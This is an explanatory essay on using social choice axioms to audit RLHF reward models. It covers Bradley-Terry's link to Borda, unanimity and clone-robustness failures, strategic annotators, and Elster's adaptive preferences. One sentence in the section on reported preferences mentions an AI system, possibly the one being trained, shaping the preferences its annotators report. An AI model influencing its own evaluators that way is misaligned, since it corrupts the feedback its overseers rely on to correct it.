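# Adaptive, Uninformed and Manipulated Preferences: What Social Choice Axioms Cannot Detect in a Learned Reward

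## What does an axiomatic audit of a learned reward check?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The field developed around elections and committees, and its researchers usually state conditions that a sensible voting rule should meet, called axioms, then prove which rules meet them. Since about 2024, computer scientists and philosophers have applied this method to the training of AI systems. Companies train large language models partly on people's judgments of the models' output. Those people often disagree, so training has to include a procedure that turns their conflicting judgments into a single standard. An axiomatic audit tests whether that procedure, or the standard it produced, meets stated axioms.

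### From comparisons to a trained model

The procedure is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a language model already trained on a large body of text and on examples of good answers. The model generates two responses to a prompt, and an annotator, a person whose judgments serve as training data, picks the better one. RLHF uses comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more readily than they can define it, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains.

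A second program, the reward model, then learns to score responses. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score, or reward, of response y, and y ≻ y′ for "an annotator prefers y to y′". Then

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

The probability that the annotator picks y depends only on the gap between y's reward and the other response's. It is 50% when the gap is 0, about 73% when the gap is 1, and about 95% when the gap is 3. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a penalty, log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap here is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. It then adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the total penalty. The resulting scoring function is the learned reward.

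The last step trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. In the idealised case, the new probability of a response is its old probability times exp(β·r(y)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. With β = 10, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the relative odds of two responses by more than seven, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the reward can become large ones in the model's behaviour.

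The Bradley-Terry formula uses a single reward function for all annotators. This suits tasks where annotators disagree only because they make errors in judging the same truth. But people can also disagree because they hold different values. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that fitting a single reward then means combining people's preferences, which is a social choice problem.

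### Profiles, rules and axioms

A profile is the full list of all annotators' preferences. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into a collective ranking or a reward. (A reward yields a ranking at once: sort the responses by score.)

The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three rules each put a different option first. Four voters rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, produces C > B > A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, produces A > B > C. Ranked pairs produces B > C > A.

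An axiom is a condition that a rule must meet on every profile in its domain. Axioms let us choose among rules without looking at who wins. Three axioms matter most in work on learned rewards. The notation w(a ≻ b) means the share of annotators who prefer a to b.

Unanimity, also called Pareto efficiency or Pareto optimality, covers the case where nobody disagrees. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the reward must rank it higher:

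if w(a ≻ b) = 1, then r(a) > r(b).

Pairwise majority consistency extends the idea to majorities. Sometimes the majority verdicts on all pairs fit together into one ranking, and then the reward must reproduce it:

if some ranking places a above b exactly when w(a ≻ b) > 1/2, for every pair, then r must induce that ranking.

Ge and colleagues add a proviso: the axiom applies only where the reward model is able to express the ranking in question.

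Robustness to near-duplicates, or approximate clones, concerns the list of responses and not the people judging them. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and a paraphrase adds almost no information about what anyone prefers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore require that adding one should barely move the reward. In symbols, for every tolerance δ > 0 there must be a distance ε > 0 such that, when a new response y′ lies within ε of an existing response y,

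|r_new(y) − r_new(y′)| ≤ δ, and |r_new(z) − r_old(z)| ≤ δ for every response z already present.

Unanimity and majority consistency exclude none of the six possible rankings in the 23-voter profile. The voters are not unanimous on any pair, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking can match all three majority preferences. Any reward would therefore pass both conditions.

### What the audits found

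In the idealised case, the reward model can give each response any score, and the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair is known. The reward fitted by Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

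The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. At the minimum of the penalty, its derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, and working this out gives

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The left side is the rate at which y actually wins, and the right side is the rate predicted by the fitted rewards. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo had the identity in 1929, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result into the RLHF literature.

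Unanimity follows directly. If everyone ranks a above b, then anyone who ranks b above some third response also ranks a above it, so a has the higher Borda score. Majority consistency can fail. Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the axiom requires the ranking A, B, C. But A gets 6 Borda points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the Bradley-Terry reward puts B first. This is not obviously a mistake, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two of the five annotators. Halpern and colleagues add that many pipelines first reduce each pair to its majority label. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win and would put A first.

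Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are in the pool, so Bradley-Terry training fails the near-duplicate axiom, as Procaccia and colleagues prove. They illustrate the failure with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. At first the reward model scored romance highest. After the experimenters added near-copies of existing descriptions, it scored art highest, though the annotators' tastes had not changed. Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. A near-copy then takes part of its neighbour's weight and barely changes the others. With these weights, the rewards stayed roughly the same when near-copies were added. The guarantee holds only relative to the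 measure of distance, which someone still has to choose.

Real reward models cannot score each response independently, because they have to generalise to responses nobody has judged. Ge and colleagues started this line of work by studying the simplest such model, in which a vector of numbers (the features) describes each response and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. They proved that fitting this linear reward with any of the usual convex losses, including Bradley-Terry's, can violate majority consistency and even unanimity. On some profiles, every annotator prefers one response to another, but the best-fitting reward ranks the preferred response lower.

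The reward that best fits annotators' comparisons can contradict a preference they all share. In the counterexample, responses have two features and annotators fall into two camps. One camp scores a response by the sum of its features, the other by the negative of its first feature. The camps therefore rank three responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. If the first camp is larger, the best compromise is a reward that counts only the first feature. Each response then gets a slightly altered copy nearby. The copy of (0, 0) has a slightly lower first feature and a second feature that is higher by twice that amount. Both camps prefer this copy to the original, because the sum of its features is higher and its first feature is lower. The reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below the original. Correcting this ranking would hardly reduce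 the total penalty because the two responses are so close together, while the disputed comparisons involve responses much farther apart and dominate the fit.

Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that avoids the problem. It fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, placing a response only where some linear reward could put it without reversing a preference that all annotators share. The rule satisfies both axioms as long as each annotator's ranking could come from a linear reward. However, it is a combinatorial procedure, not a loss that ordinary training can minimise.

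### Attempts to enforce the axioms

Much of the work published in 2026 tries to close that gap. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that making the reward more flexible than a linear one is not enough by itself. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture the same for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A linear reward does satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space evenly and all have the same length, because then no cluster of disputes can dominate the fit. No real dataset meets this condition, but it gives a target for reweighting or collecting comparisons. Majority consistency fails even then, and Hollender and Kraiczy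 doubt that it is desirable there, since a shift from 49% to 51% of the votes would switch the reward entirely from one camp's view to the other's.

Richer features have a drawback, because they can expose cycles in the pooled judgments that no reward can fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers three responses where two thirds of the judgments favour the first over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. Fitting each majority requires a reward gap of log 2, but the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero, so no reward fits all three. Coarse features may hide the cycle by treating two of the responses as identical. In experiments on real preference data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

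Another approach is to let a designer choose the voting rule by choosing the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes smooth losses modelled on Copeland's rule and on Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. Its consistency theorem for the Copeland loss covers only one pair of responses at a time, and shows that minimizing the loss gives the higher reward to the response the majority prefers. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has that property too, so the theorem alone does not settle how the new loss ranks many responses together. The paper also says that Bradley-Terry satisfies unanimity, which is true for unrestricted rewards but not for linear ones.

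*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) writes the axioms into an optimisation problem. Each response receives a linear reward plus a small individual correction, and the program finds the smallest corrections under which the axioms hold. The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a deployed system would have to use the linear part alone. A variant of the program also penalises the linear part for the pairs it gets wrong. The team tested the method on records from a deliberation experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. An ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs with a split majority. The new method reduced these to 0.44% and 1.72%, a large improvement, though measured on the same comparisons used for fitting.

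### Certifying a rule, checking a reward

Those percentages are a different kind of evidence from a theorem. An axiom is a claim about a rule on all profiles, including ones that no group of people has ever produced. Showing that a rule satisfies an axiom requires a proof, and a single counterexample, however contrived, shows that it doesn't. Nasipuri and colleagues restate unanimity and majority consistency as conditions on one reward and one profile, which anyone with the data can check pair by pair.

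If a rule is certified and training carries it out, the resulting reward will pass. Otherwise, neither result implies the other. A method that fails in theory may still produce a reward with no violations on a given dataset, and such a reward does not show what the same method would do after the next round of annotation. The near-duplicate axiom does not apply to a single reward, because it compares two training runs, one with the extra response and one without.

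*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who trained neural networks to imitate known voting rules. The networks predicted the rules' winners accurately but often broke the axioms that define those rules, especially on profiles unlike the training data. An and Du suggest that this happens partly because the profiles on which an axiom constrains the result are often rare, so a finite sample can easily miss them. They list certifying learned rules, beyond testing them on sampled profiles, as an open problem.

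Ordinary RLHF data make even the simple check difficult. Each response may appear in only one comparison, judged by one person, which makes every pair trivially unanimous. An auditor therefore needs several annotators to judge the same pairs before applying the axioms. Halpern and colleagues also point out that even if a reward passes, the behavior of a language model trained on it may still violate the same axioms.

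### Reported and benchmark preferences

All of these tests take the annotators' choices as given. Conitzer and colleagues raise the separate question of how the judgments people express relate to the preferences they actually have. A reported preference is the comparison or rating that an annotator enters, and the learning method and the axioms use only these reports. A benchmark preference is the standard for deciding whether a report is faulty. It could be, for instance, the preference the person would hold if informed and free, but theorists disagree about what it is. A corrupted report is one that departs from the benchmark, which can happen in four ways.

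People adapt their preferences to what they think is possible for them, without deciding to. An annotator who lacks facts or misreads an instruction may approve an answer whose error they cannot see, or judge something other than what the task asked about. Features of the presentation that should not matter, such as the wording of the question or the order of the responses, may change which response an annotator chooses. An AI system, possibly the one being trained, may also have helped form the preferences that annotators bring to the comparison.

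## Why can an axiom not tell a sound preference from a corrupted one?

All four kinds of corruption happen before aggregation begins. In each case, the annotator still enters an ordinary comparison, and the aggregation rule receives only that comparison.

### The proof

Let b stand for the benchmark preferences of a group of annotators. Let g be the process that turns those preferences into a profile of reports, with whatever ignorance, pressure or confusion acts along the way. Let f be the aggregation rule, which turns the profile into a reward. Then

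reward = f(g(b)).

An axiom restricts only f. Unanimity, majority consistency and robustness to near-duplicates all concern what f does with the reports it receives, and none of them involves g or b. So an audit's verdict depends only on f and the reports.

Now take two groups with benchmarks b₁ and b₂, whose reports arise through processes g₁ and g₂, and suppose the reports coincide:

g₁(b₁) = g₂(b₂) = p, although b₁ ≠ b₂.

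Both groups get the reward f(p), so any test of f(p) against p gives the same result for both. If the first group reported its benchmark preferences accurately and the second did not, no axiom on f can detect the difference.

For any corrupted profile, we can imagine another group of people whose benchmark preferences exactly match those reports. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 impossibility theorem began modern social choice theory, required an aggregation rule to work for any family of individual preferences, as Conitzer and colleagues recount. A rule that meets this requirement has to accept the corrupted profile, because other people could sincerely and rightly hold the same preferences.

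*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gives a simple version of g. An annotator puts a weight θⱼ on each feature j of a response, such as its accuracy or its length, and the true worth of a response is the weighted sum of its features. A cognitive bias multiplies each weight by a factor wⱼ, so the annotator judges by the products θⱼwⱼ. Suppose someone cares twice as much about accuracy as about length, θ = (2, 1), but their bias halves the weight on accuracy and triples the weight on length, w = (0.5, 3). Their choices match those of an unbiased person whose true weights are (1, 3), so the comparisons give information only about the products, not about θ and w separately. Dai and Fleisig suggest assuming some relationship between θ and w, which has to come from outside the data, and then guarding against the worst case that fits the votes.

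Two groups can also give the same reports but have different preferences, even when nobody in either group is mistaken. Halpern and colleagues point out that how often people choose each response does not determine how much they gain on average. Suppose annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. In one group, everyone values response y above y′ by 0.2, so y wins 55% of the time. In another, three quarters value y more by 1, and the remaining quarter value y′ more by 5. Response y again wins 55% of the time, but in this group y is worse than y′ by 0.5 on average.

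### Ten annotators and one shared mistake

Ten annotators judge three answers to a question. A is a correct explanation, B is a more polished explanation that contains an error, and C is a polite refusal. If the annotators knew the facts, seven would rank the answers A > B > C. The other three would prefer that the system avoid the subject, and would rank them C > A > B.

Borda gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, so the totals on this benchmark profile are A 17, B 7 and C 6. All ten prefer A to B, so unanimity requires A above B. Seven prefer A to C and seven prefer B to C, so majority consistency requires the ranking A, B, C. The Borda ranking meets both conditions.

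Now suppose none of the ten notices the error, and all think B is the better explanation. Seven report B > A > C and three report C > B > A. The Borda totals become B 17, A 7 and C 6. Unanimity now requires B above A, majority consistency requires the order B, A, C, and the Borda ranking again meets both.

The quality of the fit does not reveal the mistake either. With C's reward fixed at 0, Bradley-Terry training on the benchmark profile gives A a reward of about 1.82 and B about 0.16. Training on the reports swaps these two rewards. The total penalty is identical because the two datasets are the same except that A and B have traded names.

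Fewer mistakes would have done less damage. Suppose only k of the seven misjudge the pair, and the three who favour refusal judge it correctly. Each of the k moves one point from A to B, leaving A with 17 − k and B with 7 + k.

| Who mistakes B for the better answer | A | B | C | Reports favouring A over B | Top response | Both axioms hold on the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 17 | 7 | 6 | 10 of 10 | A | Yes |
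| 4 of the seven | 13 | 11 | 6 | 6 of 10 | A | Yes |
| 5 of the seven | 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 of 10 | A and B tie | Yes |
| 6 of the seven | 11 | 13 | 6 | 4 of 10 | B | Yes |
| All seven | 10 | 14 | 6 | 3 of 10 | B | Yes |
| All ten | 7 | 17 | 6 | 0 of 10 | B | Yes |

Aggregation gives real protection here, since four people can be wrong and A still comes first. The protection fails once the same mistake reaches six. The last column does not change at any point. (With five mistaken, neither A nor B has a majority over the other, so majority consistency requires no particular ranking.)

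### When unanimity demands the wrong answer

When a corruption reverses everybody's ranking of a pair, a method that satisfies unanimity on the reports must violate it on the benchmark preferences. In the earlier case where all ten are mistaken, unanimity requires r(A) > r(B) on the benchmark preferences but r(B) > r(A) on the reports, and no reward can satisfy both. This conflict arises even though unanimity looks like the safest axiom, and Halpern and colleagues describe violating it as ignoring the strongest possible signal of consensus.

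Ge and colleagues showed that a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference. If it reversed the one between A and B, it would rank the correct answer first, and an auditor would still record a violation. This doesn't justify using methods that break unanimity, because nothing makes their failures more likely to favour the correct answer. But a violation rate measures how far the reward departs from the annotators' reports, so whether a lower rate is an improvement depends on how the annotators came to agree. Ten people who checked the answer separately produce the same profile as ten who share a blind spot.

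The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) that we do not observe people's political preferences directly. People have to express them, and expressing a preference is an action that they may choose for its effects. Some voting methods reward people for expressing false preferences. The outcome can then be Pareto-optimal for the preferences people expressed but not for their real ones, and Elster concluded that everybody might prefer some other outcome.

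Elster had deliberate misreporting in mind, but the step from expressed to real preferences works the same way whatever opens the gap between them. The ten annotators are all honest, and with the facts in hand all ten would want A in place of B. (Elster's second and, in his view, perhaps more basic worry was that real preferences may themselves adapt to what people believe they can have.)

### Strategyproofness and the honest mistake

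Social choice theory does have a condition aimed at false reports. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write u for what a person wants, u′ for a misreport and q for everyone else's reports. The condition is

u(f(u, q)) ≥ u(f(u′, q)) for every u, every u′ and every q.

This is not a counterexample to the proof, even though the definition mentions real preferences, because u ranges over every preference a person could have. Whether the inequality holds depends only on f, so a mathematician can settle it without knowing what anyone wants.

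Annotators may well have motives to misreport. Reinforcement learning research in economics has begun to treat feedback as motivated, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists labelers who are inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods for learning from annotators with diverse preferences are open to manipulation. In the worst case, a single annotator can wipe out almost all of the group's benefit from the trained model by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

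Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. They therefore propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates a separate reward for each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature, because one person's exaggeration can't move a median far. It then picks the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates. An annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. This guarantee requires comparisons that cover the possible behaviours well, and it assumes that the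 model can adjust its average features independently of one another.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) get exact strategyproofness without a fixed dictator. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and they judge a system by its average effect over all the queries it will meet. Under these assumptions, two kinds of rule are strategyproof. A random dictatorship picks one participant at random and does what that person wants. Voting by issues settles each query with its own vote, in which extra support for an answer never reduces its chances. A lie about one query can only push the result towards the answer the liar likes less, and because effects add up across queries, the liar gains nothing on other queries to make up for it. Both rules are also unanimous, in the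 limited sense that the system does what participants want when they all want exactly the same things.

Even ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind if annotators choose without noise and the training queries resemble the later ones. The model's average effect then equals that of following a randomly drawn annotator on each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues also report that such a random dictatorship can lose nearly all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They did not find that pattern in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot responses and trolley problems, and the losses were limited.

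Payment is another way to encourage truthful reports. The mechanism in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) runs over many rounds and is designed to give workers who always report truthfully more influence or money than those who misreport.

None of this corrects the ten annotators' error. We can split g into two steps. First, benchmark preferences become the preferences a person actually holds, and then the person turns those into a report. Strategyproofness removes one motive for distortion in the second step and does nothing about the first. Each of the ten believes that B is better than A, so the u in the inequality is the mistaken preference, and reporting it is their best option by their own judgment. Under a random dictatorship they would get B with probability 70% and C with probability 30%, whereas their benchmark preferences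 would have given them A and C. Strategyproofness also doesn't prevent errors from an annotator who misreads the instructions, since the misreading isn't strategic.

The other safeguards also fail to separate sound preferences from corrupted ones. If a bias raises everyone's weight on polish by the same amount, the median weight rises by that amount too. Payment schemes that reward annotators for agreeing with one another also reward them when they share a mistake.

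How much this matters depends on how common strategic annotators are compared with other problems in annotation. Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing in RLHF, where there are vastly many possible responses and the output is a scoring function rather than a winner. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic annotators. The result about a single ruinous annotator doesn't contradict them, because it describes a worst case, not how often it occurs.

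### Is the point trivial?

A function can't respond to what is missing from its input, and the mathematics needed to prove this is simple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the closest formal result to this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and they call their own proof trivial. In their setting, a machine watches a person act and tries to infer the person's goals. A "planner" is whatever turns goals into behaviour, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner connects the two, because one planner produces that behaviour whatever the goals are. In the terms used here, for any profile of reports and any benchmark, some g leads from one to the other.

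In their second result, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out far-fetched ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and the argument is somewhat informal because program length depends on the programming language. Among the simplest explanations are that people want to do exactly what they do, that they want nothing and act by fixed habit, and that they want the opposite of everything they do and always choose the worst option. A realistic explanation, with particular goals and particular biases, takes longer to describe. Taking every report at face value is thus about as simple as taking every report to be backwards. We rightly dismiss the second reading because of what we know about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative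 assumption, meaning one that can't be learned from observing behaviour alone.

Researchers who prove axiomatic results mostly don't rely on axioms to tell a sound preference from a corrupted one. If people did, the argument would be worth making even though it is easy. Halpern and colleagues place the failures they study in the "feedback aggregation layer". Ge and colleagues define their axioms on the rankings that voters submit. Wojtowicz and colleagues set preference estimation aside and work with reported preferences. An and Du call axioms an "audit vocabulary" and treat ballot design as a separate open problem, asking which forms of feedback carry enough information to identify a good collective outcome.

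Conitzer and colleagues make broader claims for the research programme as a whole. They expect a principled use of social choice to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to give more accurate feedback on questions of truth. They expect the gain in accuracy because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. The table above partly supports this reasoning, since voting removes scattered errors but not shared ones. The gain therefore depends heavily on who judges and how independently they do it, which an axiom on f can't check. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge the problem, treating the choice of annotators as part of the programme and raising the question of expressed versus actual preferences themselves.

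The word "welfare" is a more likely source of confusion. Wojtowicz and colleagues report each participant's welfare under different rules and describe a method that keeps everyone's welfare above a chosen floor. They calculate welfare from each participant's choices, as economists routinely do, and the guarantee is exact within the model. By the same measure, though, seven of the ten annotators would have high welfare under a system that gave them answer B, which is wrong.

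*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that even research on pluralism in AI, which takes disagreement seriously, debates how to combine annotators' responses while assuming that the responses are preferences. The paper calls the validity of the measurement "logically prior" to aggregation. Social choice theorists have at least been open about the assumption. In 1986, Elster listed among the theory's premises that preferences are given, that they do not change during the political process, and that the available options do not cause them. Researchers who apply the axioms to annotation data also adopt these premises.

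Whether a corrupted report makes the result defective also depends on what the annotation is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three conceptions of annotation, as extension, evidence and authority, and finds that developers' technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how they collect and combine judgments. If a developer wants evidence about which answer is better, the shared mistake about A and B defeats the purpose. If annotators have the authority to decide, as voters do, their decision may stand even though they were wrong about the facts. The proof holds in both cases, but it is a much more serious problem for the first developer.

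### What reports can reveal by themselves

The proof doesn't make reports uninformative about their own quality. It says that two groups with identical reports are indistinguishable, and some reports could not have come from any group with coherent preferences. If one annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking produces those three choices. Provided that benchmark preferences form a ranking, at least one of the choices is corrupt or a slip. The cycle doesn't show which one. (A cycle in the pooled majorities is not evidence of this kind, since consistent people can produce one together, as the 23 voters did.)

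How often an annotator's own preferences form a cycle can also help detect guessing. Three comparisons among three responses can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so someone who picks at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. A rate near 25% suggests that the annotator is guessing or doesn't care. A rate near zero rules out guessing but little else. All ten annotators in the example report rankings with no cycles, both when they see the error in B and when they miss it. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about instructions. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency.

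A reward model's assumptions allow another check, but its result is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator's ranking could come from a weighted sum of the responses' features. If length is the only feature, such a sum can favour the longest response or the shortest, but never one in between. An annotator who ranks a middle-length response first therefore violates this assumption. They may have made a mistake, or they may prefer answers of moderate length, in which case the features are inadequate.

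Both checks need data that developers often don't collect. A cycle, for instance, can show up only if the same person compares all three pairs.

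## What are adaptive preferences, and why did Elster and Nussbaum object to aggregating them?

Elster raised the worry that people's preferences adapt to what they believe they can have before he wrote *The Market and the Forum*. It appears in *Sour Grapes*, his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982). The chapter is about utilitarianism, and in the versions he discusses, a society should choose whatever best satisfies its members' wants. Elster asked why wants should settle the choice if a process that pre-empts the choice may have shaped them.

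In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences will conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he does not want. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is sure he cannot have them. His exclusion produced his preference, so the preference is a poor reason for excluding him. Elster called this process adaptive preference formation, and its results adaptive preferences.

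The problem affects any theory of justice that relies on what people want. Elster thought it might even affect John Rawls's theory, which compares people's shares of "primary goods" instead of their satisfaction. Rawls still needs preferences to compare two bundles of goods when neither contains more of everything.

In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams explain why adaptive preferences are a particular problem for utilitarians. A utilitarian needs to know only how much utility each person has, much as someone adding up a country's petrol consumption needs to know only how much petrol went into each tank. An aggregation rule that uses only rankings has even less information, because it lacks the amounts of utility.

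### Adapting without meaning to

Several other processes resemble adaptation, and Elster took care to separate them. Take a farm labourer who does not want to live in the city, moves there anyway and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, in which case Elster thought that social choice should go by his new preference. Or he may simply have got used to it. The difference should show if he moves back to the country: what he learned will stay with him, but a preference based on habit will give way to the old one. (The sign is not infallible, since an addiction can be irreversible too.)

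People also restrict their own options on purpose. Some couples marry partly to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim, and in such cases the preference comes first and causes the restriction. Adaptation also differs from manipulation. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, argued that subjects adapt because constant frustration would be intolerable to them, not because their rulers benefit. Wishful thinking changes what people believe about their situation, whereas adaptation changes how they value it. Someone who misses a promotion may decide that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job was never worth having, which is adaptation.

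Adaptation is hardest to distinguish from what Elster called character planning, the deliberate changing of one's own desires that Stoic and Buddhist philosophers advised. Someone who notices that they are frustrated, understands why and sets out to want different things is acting on a desire about their own desires. The fox's tastes, by contrast, change without his noticing, through something closer to a drive than a decision.

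The results can also differ. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people want less than they could get, and it usually works by lowering their opinion of what they can't have. Character planning aims to raise their opinion of what they can have. A man in a less than perfect marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he might learn to appreciate the woman who accepted him. Either way, he prefers his wife to the alternatives, and a list of his preferences would look the same. Elster thought that, in general, we can tell adaptation from character planning only by looking at how the want came about.

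### Freedom to do otherwise and the no-reversal condition

Elster admitted that he could not define an autonomous want, one that is truly the person's own. He could list many processes that make wants non-autonomous, but could not show that a want free of all of them would be autonomous. He did propose two tests for adaptation in particular.

One test for adaptive preferences is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If someone wants to do something and knows they are free either to do it or not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped the desire, though other influences may have. Wanting to do something one is not free to do is also evidence against adaptation, because a fully adapted person would have stopped wanting it.

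Elster noted that this test suits questions about freedom better than those about welfare. Nobody has to consume a particular basket of goods, so the freedom to refuse it shows little. Even for welfare, though, the more options people have, and the more their wants go beyond those options, the less likely it is that the options shaped the wants.

The other test is a condition on preferences, which Elster offered "quite tentatively". Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, that is, two sets of options open to the same person in different circumstances. Write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y when S₁ is the feasible set, and x P₂ y if they do so when S₂ is. Then there should be no options x and y, available or not, for which

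x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

When the options change, a preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference should not reverse. Once the fox has given up on fruit, for example, he may stop caring about the difference between raspberries and strawberries, but he should not go from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries.

Elster gives the example of a person who ranks living as a free civilian, as a prisoner in a concentration camp, and as a guard in the camp. When all three are open to him, he ranks civilian first, prisoner second and guard last. Inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he ranks guard first, civilian second and prisoner last.

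| Comparison | Preferred when all three are open | Preferred inside the camp | Strict reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or prisoner | Civilian | Civilian | No |
| Civilian or guard | Civilian | Guard | Yes |
| Prisoner or guard | Prisoner | Guard | Yes |

In both situations the person's favourite way of living is available to him. Elster did not treat that as proof of adaptation, since a person may have planned it. The man's preferences violate the condition because of the two reversals. If he had become indifferent between being free and being a prisoner, while still preferring either to being a guard, he would have met the condition, and Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

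Each ranking is coherent on its own, so we can apply the condition only if we know the same person's preferences under two feasible sets. That person must also rank options they cannot have, as the man in the camp does when he compares being a guard with being free.

Even two observations may not be enough to identify an adaptive preference. The labourer who learned to like the city also reversed a strict preference, and his new preference is the better guide. To distinguish him from someone who merely got used to the city, we would have to send him back to the country and ask again. The condition can also miss adaptation. A prisoner who became indifferent to freedom through despair would satisfy it, as the Stoic does. And if someone has had the same narrow options all their life, we have no second feasible set to compare.

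### The Industrial Revolution

Elster built his case against utilitarianism on a question from economic history. Historians have long argued about whether the Industrial Revolution raised or lowered living standards in Britain between 1750 and 1850, comparing wages, mortality, sickness and employment. Elster asked what we should say if people's wants rose faster than the new economy could satisfy them.

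Let x be pre-industrial society, y the industrial society that replaced it, and z a more industrialised society in which more people enjoy the benefits. What people want depends on the society they live in. People with pre-industrial wants rank x highest, while those with industrial wants rank z above y and y above x. But people in y are so frustrated that their total satisfaction is lower than in x. The totals below are invented to fit this description.

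| Society | Total satisfaction by pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| x, pre-industrial | 10 | 4 |
| y, industrial | 8 | 6 |
| z, more industrialised | 7 | 9 |

People in x have pre-industrial wants, so their total is 10, while people in y have industrial wants, so their total is 6. They were happier in x, but going back with their new wants would make them less happy than they are in y, because the total would fall to 4.

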